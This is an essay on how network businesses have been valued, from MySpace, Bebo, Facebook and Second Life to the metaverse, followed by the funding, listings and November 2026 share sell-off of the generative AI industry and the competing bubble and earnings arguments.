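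In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe (2006) answered his critics with good humour. He was not sorry that he had helped inflate the internet bubble by promoting the law. But he called it "a vision thing", most useful for small networks near their break-even size, and admitted that he had never tested it against numbers. He thought the value of a connection might even fall once a network grew too big, and he challenged his critics to test the rules on real data.

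Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, measured a network's value by its annual revenue. Facebook's monthly users rose 2.3-fold, from 1.23 billion in 2013 to 2.80 billion in 2020. Its revenue rose elevenfold, from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion, which is close to the cube of the rise in users.

This is weaker evidence for the optimists than it seems. Costs also grew with the cube of users, which removes the advantage the original argument relied on. Facebook got better at selling advertisements during those years, so a curve based only on user numbers overstates the effect of size. Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, lost users between 2018 and 2019 while its revenue grew by almost a fifth, so something other than size was clearly raising revenue. Both companies also won their markets, and a study of networks that people left would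 have produced a very different curve.

### MySpace and Bebo

News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media group, bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005. The price soon looked low, as Google agreed in 2006 to pay $900 million for the right to sell advertising on the site, and by 2007 MySpace had 300 million registered users and a valuation of $12 billion, according to the International Business Times' *News Corp sells MySpace Website to Specific Media for just $35m*. Viacom's chief executive, Tom Freston, lost his job largely because the media company had failed to buy MySpace.

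Then people moved to Facebook. MySpace's yearly advertising revenue fell from more than $600 million to about $180 million, and in June 2011 News Corporation sold the site for about $35 million. Digital Trends' *News Corp. lost a quarter of a billion dollars on MySpace sale* reports a $254 million loss on the deal, but the Christian Science Monitor's *MySpace finally sold for some $35 million* says Google's payments had already covered the original purchase. Both can be right, since the loss is the difference between the sale price and MySpace's remaining value on the company's books in 2011. The second claim is a little generous, because MySpace had to pay its running costs out of Google's payments. Anyone who bought at the $12 billion valuation would have lost nearly all their money.

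AOL bought Bebo, a social network popular in Britain, for $850 million in 2008, when MySpace still led the market. Facebook overtook MySpace that April, according to Fortune's *What's next for Bebo* (2010). Bebo lost 10 million users between December 2008 and February 2010, leaving it with 12.7 million, The Independent reported. AOL sold it in 2010 for between $2.5 million and $10 million. Bebo's founder bought it back for $1 million in 2013, according to Om.co's *849 million reasons why Bebo was a mistake for AOL*.

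Bebo kept 56% of its users over those fourteen months. At a fixed value per user, it would have sold for more than $450 million, but the price per user fell from about $37 to less than $1. Buyers had paid for expected growth. The network effect that was supposed to protect the leader also speeds up its decline, because when users leave, their remaining friends become worth less to a buyer too.

### Facebook

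Microsoft (2007) announced on 24 October 2007 that it would invest $240 million in Facebook, which then had nearly 50 million active users. The stake was 1.6%, so

$240 million / 0.016 = $15 billion, and $15 billion / 50 million = $300 a user

Scepticism about the price Microsoft paid for its stake in Facebook was reasonable after GeoCities. Varhol (2007), in *Microsoft Antes Up for Facebook*, calculated that the deal valued Facebook at $306 per user and asked whether the company could be worth it. Facebook was three and a half years old and expected about $150 million of revenue that year (Stone, 2007, *Microsoft buys stake in facebook*). That was about $3 per user, so the valuation was about 100 times that year's expected revenue. CDRinfo's *Microsoft to Buy Facebook Stake For $240 Million* compared the valuation with the market values of Gap and Marriott, and quoted a view that the price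 made sense only if Facebook became something like an operating system for the internet.

Microsoft defended the price by pointing to Facebook's growth. Executive Kevin Johnson expected the site to pass 200 million members and eventually 300 million, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Opens Checkbook For Facebook, Deal Values Network At $15 Billion* (2007). At 300 million members, the $15 billion valuation would come to $50 a user. Microsoft also got the exclusive right to sell Facebook's outside advertising abroad, and it kept Google out of the deal. Some of the $240 million therefore paid for things other than the shares, and nobody had offered $15 billion for the whole company.

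By January 2011 Goldman Sachs was investing in Facebook at a valuation of $50 billion, and Dan Primack wrote a column in Fortune headlined *Let's give Steve Ballmer some credit*, referring to Microsoft's chief executive. Facebook went public on 18 May 2012 at $38 a share, which valued it at about $104 billion, roughly a hundred times its 2011 profit. By early September the shares had fallen below $18. People were moving from computers to phones, where Facebook had barely begun to sell advertisements, and the lock-ups that kept insiders from selling their shares were expiring. Phone advertising then grew very fast, and the shares were back at $38 in the summer of 2013. In 2016 Facebook made a profit of $10 billion on revenue of $27.5 billion, Fortune (2017) reported. Microsoft had invested at a valuation equal to about eighteen months of that profit.

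Skeptics in 2007 had a point that $300 per Facebook user was too high. Facebook's 2016 profit was a little over $5 for each of its nearly 1.9 billion monthly users, which makes a user worth a little over $100, assuming 5% growth and a 10% required return. But the skeptics were wrong about the number of users, which rose almost fortyfold. The next table compares the deals.

| Company | Deal | Price or valuation | Monthly users | Value per user |
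|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities | Yahoo, 1999 | $3.6 billion | 19 million | $189 |
| Blue Mountain Arts | Excite, 1999 | $780 million | 9.2 million | $85 |
| Facebook | Microsoft stake, 2007 | $15 billion | 50 million | $300 |
| Bebo | AOL, 2008 | $850 million | about 23 million | $37 |
| Facebook | Public listing, 2012 | $104 billion | 901 million | $115 |
| WhatsApp | Facebook, 2014 | $19 billion | 450 million | $42 |

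Facebook had the highest value per user in the table and was the best investment. That does not make a high value per user a good sign, since Yahoo's was four times as high in January 1999, at $1,211, and Yahoo never matched Facebook's success. The ratio leaves out how many users a company will have later, which mattered more in these cases than anything it includes. Facebook also valued companies by their users when it made acquisitions. In 2012 it bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app with about 30 million users and no revenue, for $1 billion, and it bought WhatsApp two years later. Both purchases helped protect Facebook from losing its users to a newer network, as MySpace had.

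### Why headline valuations mislead

The $15 billion headline valuation was the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares. This method treats all shares as equal, but shares in private companies usually differ, and Microsoft had bought preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Court papers from a lawsuit later showed that an appraisal had valued Facebook's ordinary shares at $8.88 each, about a quarter of what Microsoft paid. At that price, the company was worth less than $4 billion.

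A start-up's headline valuation can exceed what the company is worth even when nobody has made a mistake. In an invented example, a start-up has 90 ordinary shares and sells 10 new preferred shares for $10 million each, which gives a headline valuation of 100 × $10 million = $1 billion. If somebody buys the company, the new investors have the right to take their $100 million back first. The company is equally likely to be sold for $1 billion or $200 million. The new investors get $100 million either way, so they have paid a fair price. The ordinary shareholders get $900 million in the first case and $100 million in the second, an average of $500 million, or about $5.6 million a share. The whole company is therefore worth $600 million on average, $400 million less than its headline valuation.

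In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) estimated the fair value of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to value each class of share according to its rights. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above it. Ordinary shares, which employees typically hold, were 56% overvalued. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were no longer unicorns.

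The rights that caused this were fairly common. In 30% of the companies, the latest investors had the right to be repaid before all others. In 24% they could block a public listing at a low price, and in 15% the company had guaranteed them a return if it listed. The payments company Square promised such a return in 2014, when a funding round valued it at $6 billion. Those investors paid $15.46 a share, but Square listed a year later at $9. It had to give them extra shares to make up the difference, and other shareholders bore the cost. Square was worth $2.66 billion just before the listing, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

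A company in trouble can raise its headline valuation by offering new investors better protection, since they will then pay more per share. The study does not show whether there was a bubble in unicorns, because its model assumes that the newest investors paid the right price and calculates the value of the other shares from it. If those investors were too optimistic, the true overvaluation was larger than 48%.

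### Second Life

Virtual worlds are shared three-dimensional spaces in which people move about as animated figures called avatars. Second Life, which the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003, let its residents build things and sell them for Linden dollars, exchangeable for real ones. In May 2006 BusinessWeek's cover featured a resident who traded in virtual property. American Apparel opened a shop in Second Life, and Reebok, Toyota, Dell and IBM set up premises. Reuters appointed a correspondent there, and Sweden opened an embassy. According to Elon University, a headline session at MIT's emerging technologies conference in autumn 2007 linked Second Life with Google Earth.

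The press usually quoted Second Life's number of registered residents, which was around 8 million in the summer of 2007. That figure included people who had made an avatar once and never come back, and it counted every extra avatar a person made. Only about a fifth had logged in over the previous two months, and a few tens of thousands were online at any one time, spread across a very large map. Companies that had built shops there found them empty, and American Apparel closed its shop after about a year.

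In April 2007 the research firm Gartner forecast that 80% of active internet users would have a "second life" by the end of 2011, though not necessarily in Second Life. In *Gartner Gets an Avatar* (2007), Hunter Walk, who had named Second Life while at Linden Lab, doubted that the forecast was hyperbole and pointed to the growth of children's worlds such as Club Penguin. In *80% with a Second Life* (2007), Downes called the forecast ridiculous. He saw an outside chance that 80% would have tried a virtual world once, but no chance that they would be active in one.

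Gartner's forecast would have required well over a billion people to use virtual worlds by 2011. Second Life had about a million monthly users in 2013, out of 36 million accounts. Gartner had, however, advised most companies to limit their spending until the worlds had matured, according to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*. A year after the forecast, it estimated that nine in ten corporate projects in virtual worlds failed within eighteen months. Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, survived mainly on what it charged residents for virtual land.

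Some Second Life residents lost real savings in Ginko Financial, a bank that existed only inside the virtual world and promised depositors more than 40% a year. At that rate a debt doubles about every two years, and few honest investments could have earned that much. In Hyman Minsky's terms, Ginko was almost certainly a Ponzi borrower. In July 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, and worried residents rushed to withdraw their money. Ginko stopped paying and closed in August, owing about 200 million Linden dollars, or roughly $750,000. In January 2008 Linden Lab barred anyone without a real banking licence from offering interest.

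### The metaverse, 2021–2023

Investors returned to virtual worlds during the pandemic. Roblox, a platform on which mostly young users make and play games, listed in March 2021 and was worth about $38 billion after its first day of trading. It had averaged 32.6 million daily users in 2020, so its market value was almost $1,200 per daily user. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a proposed network of connected virtual worlds. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that a billion people would use the metaverse within a decade.

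Reality Labs, the division of Meta that makes headsets and virtual worlds, had operating losses of $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023, a total of $40 billion. Its revenue over the same years was about $6.3 billion and fell each year. Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in the autumn of 2022. Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. Some of the $40 billion went into glasses and other devices that may yet pay off, so not all of it is a loss on virtual worlds.

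Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Spending on the metaverse was one reason, but Apple had also made it harder to target advertisements on iPhones, TikTok was taking users' time, and interest rates were rising. The shares nearly tripled in 2023 after Meta cut costs, although its metaverse division, Reality Labs, lost more that year than in any previous year. Meta could carry these losses because it funded them from advertising revenue, whereas the telecom companies of 2001 had relied on borrowed money.

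In November 2021 an investment firm paid $4.3 million for a plot of virtual land in a world called The Sandbox. In Decentraland, another virtual world, the average price of a plot fell from about $37,000 in February 2022 to about $5,000 that August. Anyone could start another world with more land, though sellers stressed that the number of plots in each world was fixed. In October 2022 one data service counted 38 daily active users in Decentraland, but it included only people who had made a transaction. The managers put the true figure at about 8,000. Decentraland's currency was then worth more than $1 billion in total, or over $125,000 per daily user even by the managers' count.

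Roblox, by contrast, did attract users, with 68 million a day by 2023, more than double the 2020 figure. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the product but overpaid for the shares, which lost over 80% between November 2021 and May 2022 and did not pass their old high until 2025.

### Early leaders and late markets

Social networking became as big as its promoters had hoped in 1998, but most of the profit went to Facebook, which did not exist then. An investor who put $100 into each of theglobe.com, GeoCities, MySpace, Bebo and Facebook at the prices above, and held the businesses until May 2012, would have roughly broken even. The first four would have returned less than $10 combined, and the Facebook stake would have been worth a little over $500. By the end of 2016 the Facebook stake would have been worth about $1,600, but ordinary investors could not buy Facebook in 2007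 because it was still private. Today's leading AI companies already have large numbers of users, as MySpace did.

If investors in virtual worlds were wrong, they were wrong about the timing. In February 2022 Gartner again forecast wide adoption, with a quarter of people spending at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. That would be about 2 billion people, some thirty times the daily users of Roblox in 2023. The believers may still turn out to be right, but for an investor who requires 10% a year, a dollar that arrives fifteen years late is worth 24 cents. A company that borrowed to invest early may also fail before the returns arrive.

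## How generative AI has been funded, 2022 to December 2026

Generative AI gained users much faster than virtual worlds did. The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and about 100 million people visited it in January. That month Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI, which spent much of its money renting Microsoft's computers. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier, and most of the industry now works this way.

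### Who pays whom

Nvidia and a few rivals design the chips that run AI models. Hyperscalers buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Firms such as CoreWeave do the same on a smaller scale, but without a large older business to pay for it. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent this computing power to train their models and answer users' requests. Application start-ups build products on top of the models, such as coding assistants and legal research tools. Some companies do several of these jobs, such as Google, which designs chips, rents out computing power and develops its own models.

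If a law firm pays a start-up $100 for a research tool, the start-up might pay $60 of that to a model developer, which might pay $40 to a cloud company. The three would together report $200 of revenue, although only $100 came from a customer outside the industry, so adding up AI revenue across companies exaggerates demand. The cloud company had to buy its chips before this money arrived. The chip maker records that sale as revenue at once, while the cloud company spreads the cost over several years, so the profits of an AI boom appear first at the chip makers.

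Cloud companies also invest in the AI developers that are their customers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and InterCapital reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at between $135 billion and $160 billion and Google's at about 14% of the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic for users, but nearly half of its revenue comes through their online marketplaces, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

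### Private rounds and headline valuations

The table gives the headline valuations of the three best-known American start-ups that develop models. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the third, his start-up xAI, in February 2026.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $86 billion | $18 billion | $24 billion |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion | $80 billion |
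| September 2025 to January 2026 | $500 billion | $183 billion | about $230 billion |
| February to May 2026 | $852 billion | $965 billion | $250 billion |

These figures have the weakness that Gornall and Strebulaev found in the headline valuations of other private companies. The amounts the companies raised in cash are smaller but still unprecedented. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, then a record for a private company, and Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion a year later. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round on 28 May 2026.

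Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold in fourteen months. Between its funding rounds in February and May 2026, its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, but its annualised revenue grew faster, from $14 billion to $47 billion, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February. Some smaller companies raised money without any sales. Thinking Machines Lab, which a former OpenAI executive founded in February 2025, had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion by July, before it had released a product.

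### Capital expenditure

Most of the boom's funding has come from the hyperscalers' own budgets. These approximate totals are summed from the quarterly reports of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the four |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $150 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $250 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $720–740 billion |

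In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet told investors that it had spent $51.4 billion and still expected to spend $195–205 billion for the year. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January the four companies' forecasts totaled a little over $640 billion.

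The combined spending forecast was slightly lower in October than in July because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Amazon and Alphabet both said they would spend much more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. The spending has become hard to pay for out of current income, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

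The totals are an imperfect measure of AI spending. Amazon's include warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about 65% of its third-quarter figure. Meta's capital expenditure will exclude most of the cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, about $41 billion in total, because Meta owns only 20% of them and will rent the finished buildings. The table also omits Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and other large builders.

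### Anthropic's accounts

Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew model developers' finances mainly from leaks. On 26 October, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results a week later. The table uses figures from Nolan's report and from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The adjusted margin excludes staff pay in shares and certain charitable donations.

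| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. The company blamed its return to a loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

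Anthropic's prospectus reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, which is its most alarming number but probably its least informative. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $100 note can be exchanged for shares now worth $500, the company records a $400 loss, although it has paid nobody anything. The notes still cost the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company, but the loss arose because the shares had become more valuable.

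Commentators disagree about whether these accounts show that Anthropic is profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it is, while Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, calls it "nowhere near profitable" and cites its $42 billion loss in 2025. Mowshowitz has the better case on cash, since the business took in $3.9 billion more than it paid in running costs in the first half of 2026. But pay in shares is also a cost to the owners, and counting it, Anthropic has had one profitable quarter out of three in 2026.

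Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its larger exposure is the roughly $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases it has signed, nearly all for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, though the payments are spread over roughly two decades.

### The 2026 listings

SpaceX sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $85.7 billion, more than any company before it. The valuation is a poor measure of how investors valued AI, because they were also paying for rockets and a satellite internet service. Anthropic was the first leading model developer focused solely on AI to list.

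Anthropic raised $93.5 billion when it went public in November 2026, a record for a listing, though less than OpenAI had raised privately in March. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. They opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at about $97. On 24 November they fell below $83, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), after losing about a quarter of their opening price in three trading days.

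Press reports valued Anthropic at between $1.3 trillion and $2 trillion on that first day. The estimates differed partly because the share price was falling and partly because the reports counted different numbers of shares. About 13 billion shares existed, but a "fully diluted" count, which adds those that employees and others may still receive, comes to about 18 billion. At $83 a share, the fully diluted value was about $1.5 trillion.

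The public bought only about 8.5% of the existing shares, a smaller proportion than dot-com companies usually sold, but the scarcity did not keep the price up for long. Index funds will also have to buy shares, whatever investors think of the company, because they must own what their index contains. Reuters cites an estimate that they could take up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, separately bought $26 billion of shares at the listing price, and most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing.

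Buyers of Anthropic's shares get little control over the company. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose a majority of the board.

### From the October record to 4 December

The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, set a record in early October 2026. By 2 November it had fallen more than 10%, its third drop of that size that year, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). The strategist Steve Sosnick told MarketWatch that investors were questioning their old assumption that "all money spent on artificial intelligence was well spent".

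In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq 100 lost 10.4% and an index of chip makers lost 17.1%, the chip index's worst week since 2001, according to Faisal's *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (2026). During trading that Friday, the Nasdaq 100 stood more than 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. It reached that level again on 25 November, by which time the fall had wiped out more than $8.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg figures in *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Bloomberg still treated the bear market as unconfirmed because both lows came during trading and the convention is to count closing prices.

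Shares recovered most of their losses before the close on 25 November and rose again two days later. They fell again on 4 December.

| Closing level | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 6,910 | 22,618 |
| 27 November | 7,298 | 24,130 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 24,187 |

The Nasdaq Composite, which covers every share on the exchange, fell 2.4% on 4 December, but this only erased the gains of the preceding days. Both indexes ended the week close to where they began and well above their levels on 20 November.

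### Sorting the causes

News reports usually offered several causes at once, and the order of events and the differences between shares help to tell them apart.

The effect of interest rates is the hardest to separate from that of AI. Inflation was rising, and by the end of November traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its rate in December. Higher rates raise the return that investors require, which, under the growth formula, reduces the value of fast-growing companies most. If two companies will each pay 1 next year and the required return rises from 10% to 10.5%, the one whose payments grow 8% a year falls in value from 50 to 40, a loss of 20%, while the one whose payments grow 5% a year loses only 9%. AI shares would therefore have fallen further than others even without any bad news about AI.

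On 4 December a weak jobs report lowered the yield on ten-year government bonds from 5.08% to 5.02%, which should have helped fast-growing companies most. Technology shares fell 3.8% instead, while more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The main AI news that day was that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its own target, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7%, and the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) gives the OpenAI news as a reason. Although this was only one day, it is strong evidence that doubts about AI income were moving prices independently of bond yields.

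The fall in share prices in the week to 20 November seems less specific to AI, because the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies, which gives technology less weight, fell 8%.

Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week before Anthropic's listing. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and its shares jumped about 30% that day and lifted other AI shares. The affair clearly hurt the whole sector, but the Nasdaq 100 was already down more than 10% before Huang left, and selling resumed within two days of his return. Nvidia accounted for only about 23% of the index's fall from its record, though some of the rest came from other chip makers that investors may have sold for fear of tighter export rules.

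One worry after Huang's departure from Nvidia was how a new chief executive would handle the company's investments in other AI firms and its guarantees of their debts.

Politics probably mattered less at the start. The Democrats won the congressional elections on 3 November, a day after the index had already fallen 10%. Several winning candidates had campaigned against new data centres, and Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) names the prospect of tougher AI regulation as one reason for the bad month. *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) reports that new tariff proposals added to the selling on 25 November. No single day's trading shows the effect of the elections alone. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so investors could only guess how far it would limit data centre construction.

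## Two opposed readings: a repeat of 2000, or spending backed by earnings

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 fits two opposite accounts of the boom. Sceptics can take it as the start of the crash they predicted. Defenders can blame the upheaval at Nvidia and rising interest rates, and point out that the biggest spenders still earn very large profits. Both camps stated their views well before November, and many of their predictions are now old enough to check.

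### The case for a repeat

Most sceptics accept that AI works, but they argue that investors have seen this combination before: a real technology, a story that can justify any price, spending far ahead of sales, and suppliers who fund their own customers.

Michael Burry, who made his name by betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, compares Nvidia with Cisco, which makes internet routers. Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, making it the most valuable company in the world, and then lost more than 80%. In November 2025 Burry wrote that there was once again "a Cisco at the center of it all" and that its name was Nvidia, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*.

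Cisco is a more worrying precedent than Pets.com because it was a good business. Burry stresses that the leading technology companies of the late 1990s were highly profitable. Dubach notes in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* that Cisco stayed profitable after the crash. Even so, investors who bought at the peak waited more than twenty years for the share price to recover. Cisco's sales depended on telecom companies that were borrowing to build networks, and when those companies ran out of money, it had to write off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

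Burry does not dispute that Nvidia's chips are selling, but he argued in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026) that a small group of customers is buying them for "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". He also argued that changes in these customers' demand are amplified up the supply chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 chips and replaces 20,000 a year. It orders 70,000 if it also wants 50% more capacity, but 40,000 if it wants only 20% more. Nvidia's sales to that customer would be 43% lower in the second case, although the customer would still be growing.

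Burry also thinks Nvidia's customers report profits that are too high because they spread the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimates that this will understate depreciation, the yearly charge for that cost, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) gives the example of chips that cost $10 billion, which reduce profit by $1.67 billion a year over six years but by $3.33 billion a year over three.

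The same example shows why the industry's earnings are weak evidence that the spending is sound. If Nvidia can make those chips for $4 billion, it reports a $6 billion profit when it sells them. The buyer reports a cost of $1.67 billion that year, so their combined profit is $4.3 billion before anyone has paid to use AI.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the company's software keeps its chips useful for a long time, and Nvidia pointed analysts to older chips that are still in use. Burry answered that he was worried about newer chips, which could become obsolete between 2026 and 2028, according to Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*. The dispute can't be settled until the newer chips have aged.

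Burry has a financial stake in the argument. Quartz reported that in autumn 2025 his fund held put options, which gain value when a share falls, on a million Nvidia shares worth about $187 million. According to Parameter, Burry said his positions against Nvidia and the software company Palantir had cost only about $10 million each. He has since closed the fund to outside investors and sells a newsletter for $39 a month.

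Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the asset manager GMO, is just as gloomy. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* quotes him as seeing a "slim to none" chance that the rally will avoid a bust. 金融界's *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (2026) summarises a conversation in which he argues that the seven largest US technology companies earned huge profits for a decade because each dominated a separate market, but that AI now has them competing for the same one. He asks when all the main players in any market have ever made outsized profits at once. His closest parallel is the railways, which changed the world while most of their investors lost money.

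Grantham gains if investors agree with him, since his firm, GMO, favours cheap shares. In *Investor Jeremy Grantham on AI Stocks* (Smith, 2026), he advised people to move money from assets that had hugely outperformed into cheaper ones. But his views have also hurt GMO, whose assets fell from $30 billion to $20 billion during the dot-com boom while rivals of the same size grew to $50 billion. In the four years after the crash, GMO's assets rose to $165 billion.

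His colleagues Inker and Pease (2026), in *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, consider whether a flood of new shares could end the boom even if demand for AI holds up. Ofek and Richardson explained the dot-com crash in a similar way. SpaceX and Anthropic together sold about $179 billion of shares in 2026.

Paul Kedrosky, a partner at the venture capital firm SK Ventures, calculated in 2025 that spending on AI data centres made up a larger share of US output than spending on telecom networks had at its peak. He warned that technology companies were moving from spending their own cash to borrowing, partly through separate legal entities that keep debt off their books.

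Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and retired New York University professor, is unusual among these sceptics because he doubts the technology itself. He has long argued that systems like ChatGPT will remain unreliable without a different design. He has founded AI companies and sells books and a newsletter that criticise the industry.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
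|---|---|---|
| Grantham, January 2021 | US shares were in an "epic bubble" that would last until early summer at the latest | The S&P 500 peaked a year later, fell 25%, and by 4 December 2026 was almost double its January 2021 level |
| Burry, January 2023 | "Sell" | He admitted his mistake that March; the index has risen 79% since his warning |
| Marcus, August 2023 | Generative AI might be a dud, with revenue only in the hundreds of millions of dollars | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026 |
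| Marcus, March 2024 | Price wars, no lasting advantage for any developer, modest profits | Broadly right for 2024; price cuts continued in 2026 |
| Kedrosky, 2025 | Borrowing would replace cash flow | Right: three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Burry, November 2025 | Nvidia is the new Cisco | The shares are down, but there has been no collapse in sales |

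Grantham also identified the bubbles in Japan in 1989, internet shares in 2000 and US housing before 2008. He says the 2022 fall would have continued if ChatGPT had not interrupted it. That may be true, but an investor who followed his 2021 warning still missed a doubling in share prices.

The record on Nvidia is mixed. Burry's fund held its options when a share cost about $187. Nvidia closed at $166.19 on 12 November 2026, the day Jensen Huang resigned, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Ishtiaque reported in *Michael Burry Says 'Get Out' of Nvidia Stock* (2026) that Burry then told shareholders to get out because he thought Huang's exit could weaken the relationships behind the company's growth. Huang returned eleven days later.

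Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, although the company had just published strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Cisco's shares fell because its customers stopped buying. Nvidia's customers are still buying, so the fall in Nvidia's shares does not yet confirm Burry's comparison of the two companies.

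Kedrosky, who tracked the money, has done best of the four so far, and Marcus did worst when he bet against the technology. None of them has shown much skill at predicting dates. Other forecasts have yet to be tested. In September 2026 John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics gave 2027 as his "best guess" for when the bubble would begin to burst, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* His firm, which sells forecasts to investors, also expects the S&P 500 to fall by at least 20% that year.

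### The case that earnings back the spending

On 29 October 2025, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told reporters that the AI boom differed from the dot-com one because the highly valued companies "actually have earnings". He added that data centre spending did not depend much on interest rates, since companies were acting on long-run judgements about productivity. Powell was not selling AI products, but a central banker has good reason not to alarm the markets.

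The same month, Peter Oppenheimer's team at Goldman Sachs published a note headed "Why we are not in a bubble... yet". Goldman earns fees when technology companies sell shares and bonds, but anyone can check the team's reasons. The team argued that profits rather than speculation had driven most of the rise in share prices, and that the leading companies had unusually strong finances. It also argued that a few established companies dominated AI, whereas most bubbles form when new companies and investors crowd in.

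Those reasons have weakened since 2025. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion, Duprey reports, even as its cloud revenue grew 39%. The public has also begun to buy shares in newer AI companies. Powell's point about interest rates applied best to companies spending their own cash, and it weakens as they borrow more.

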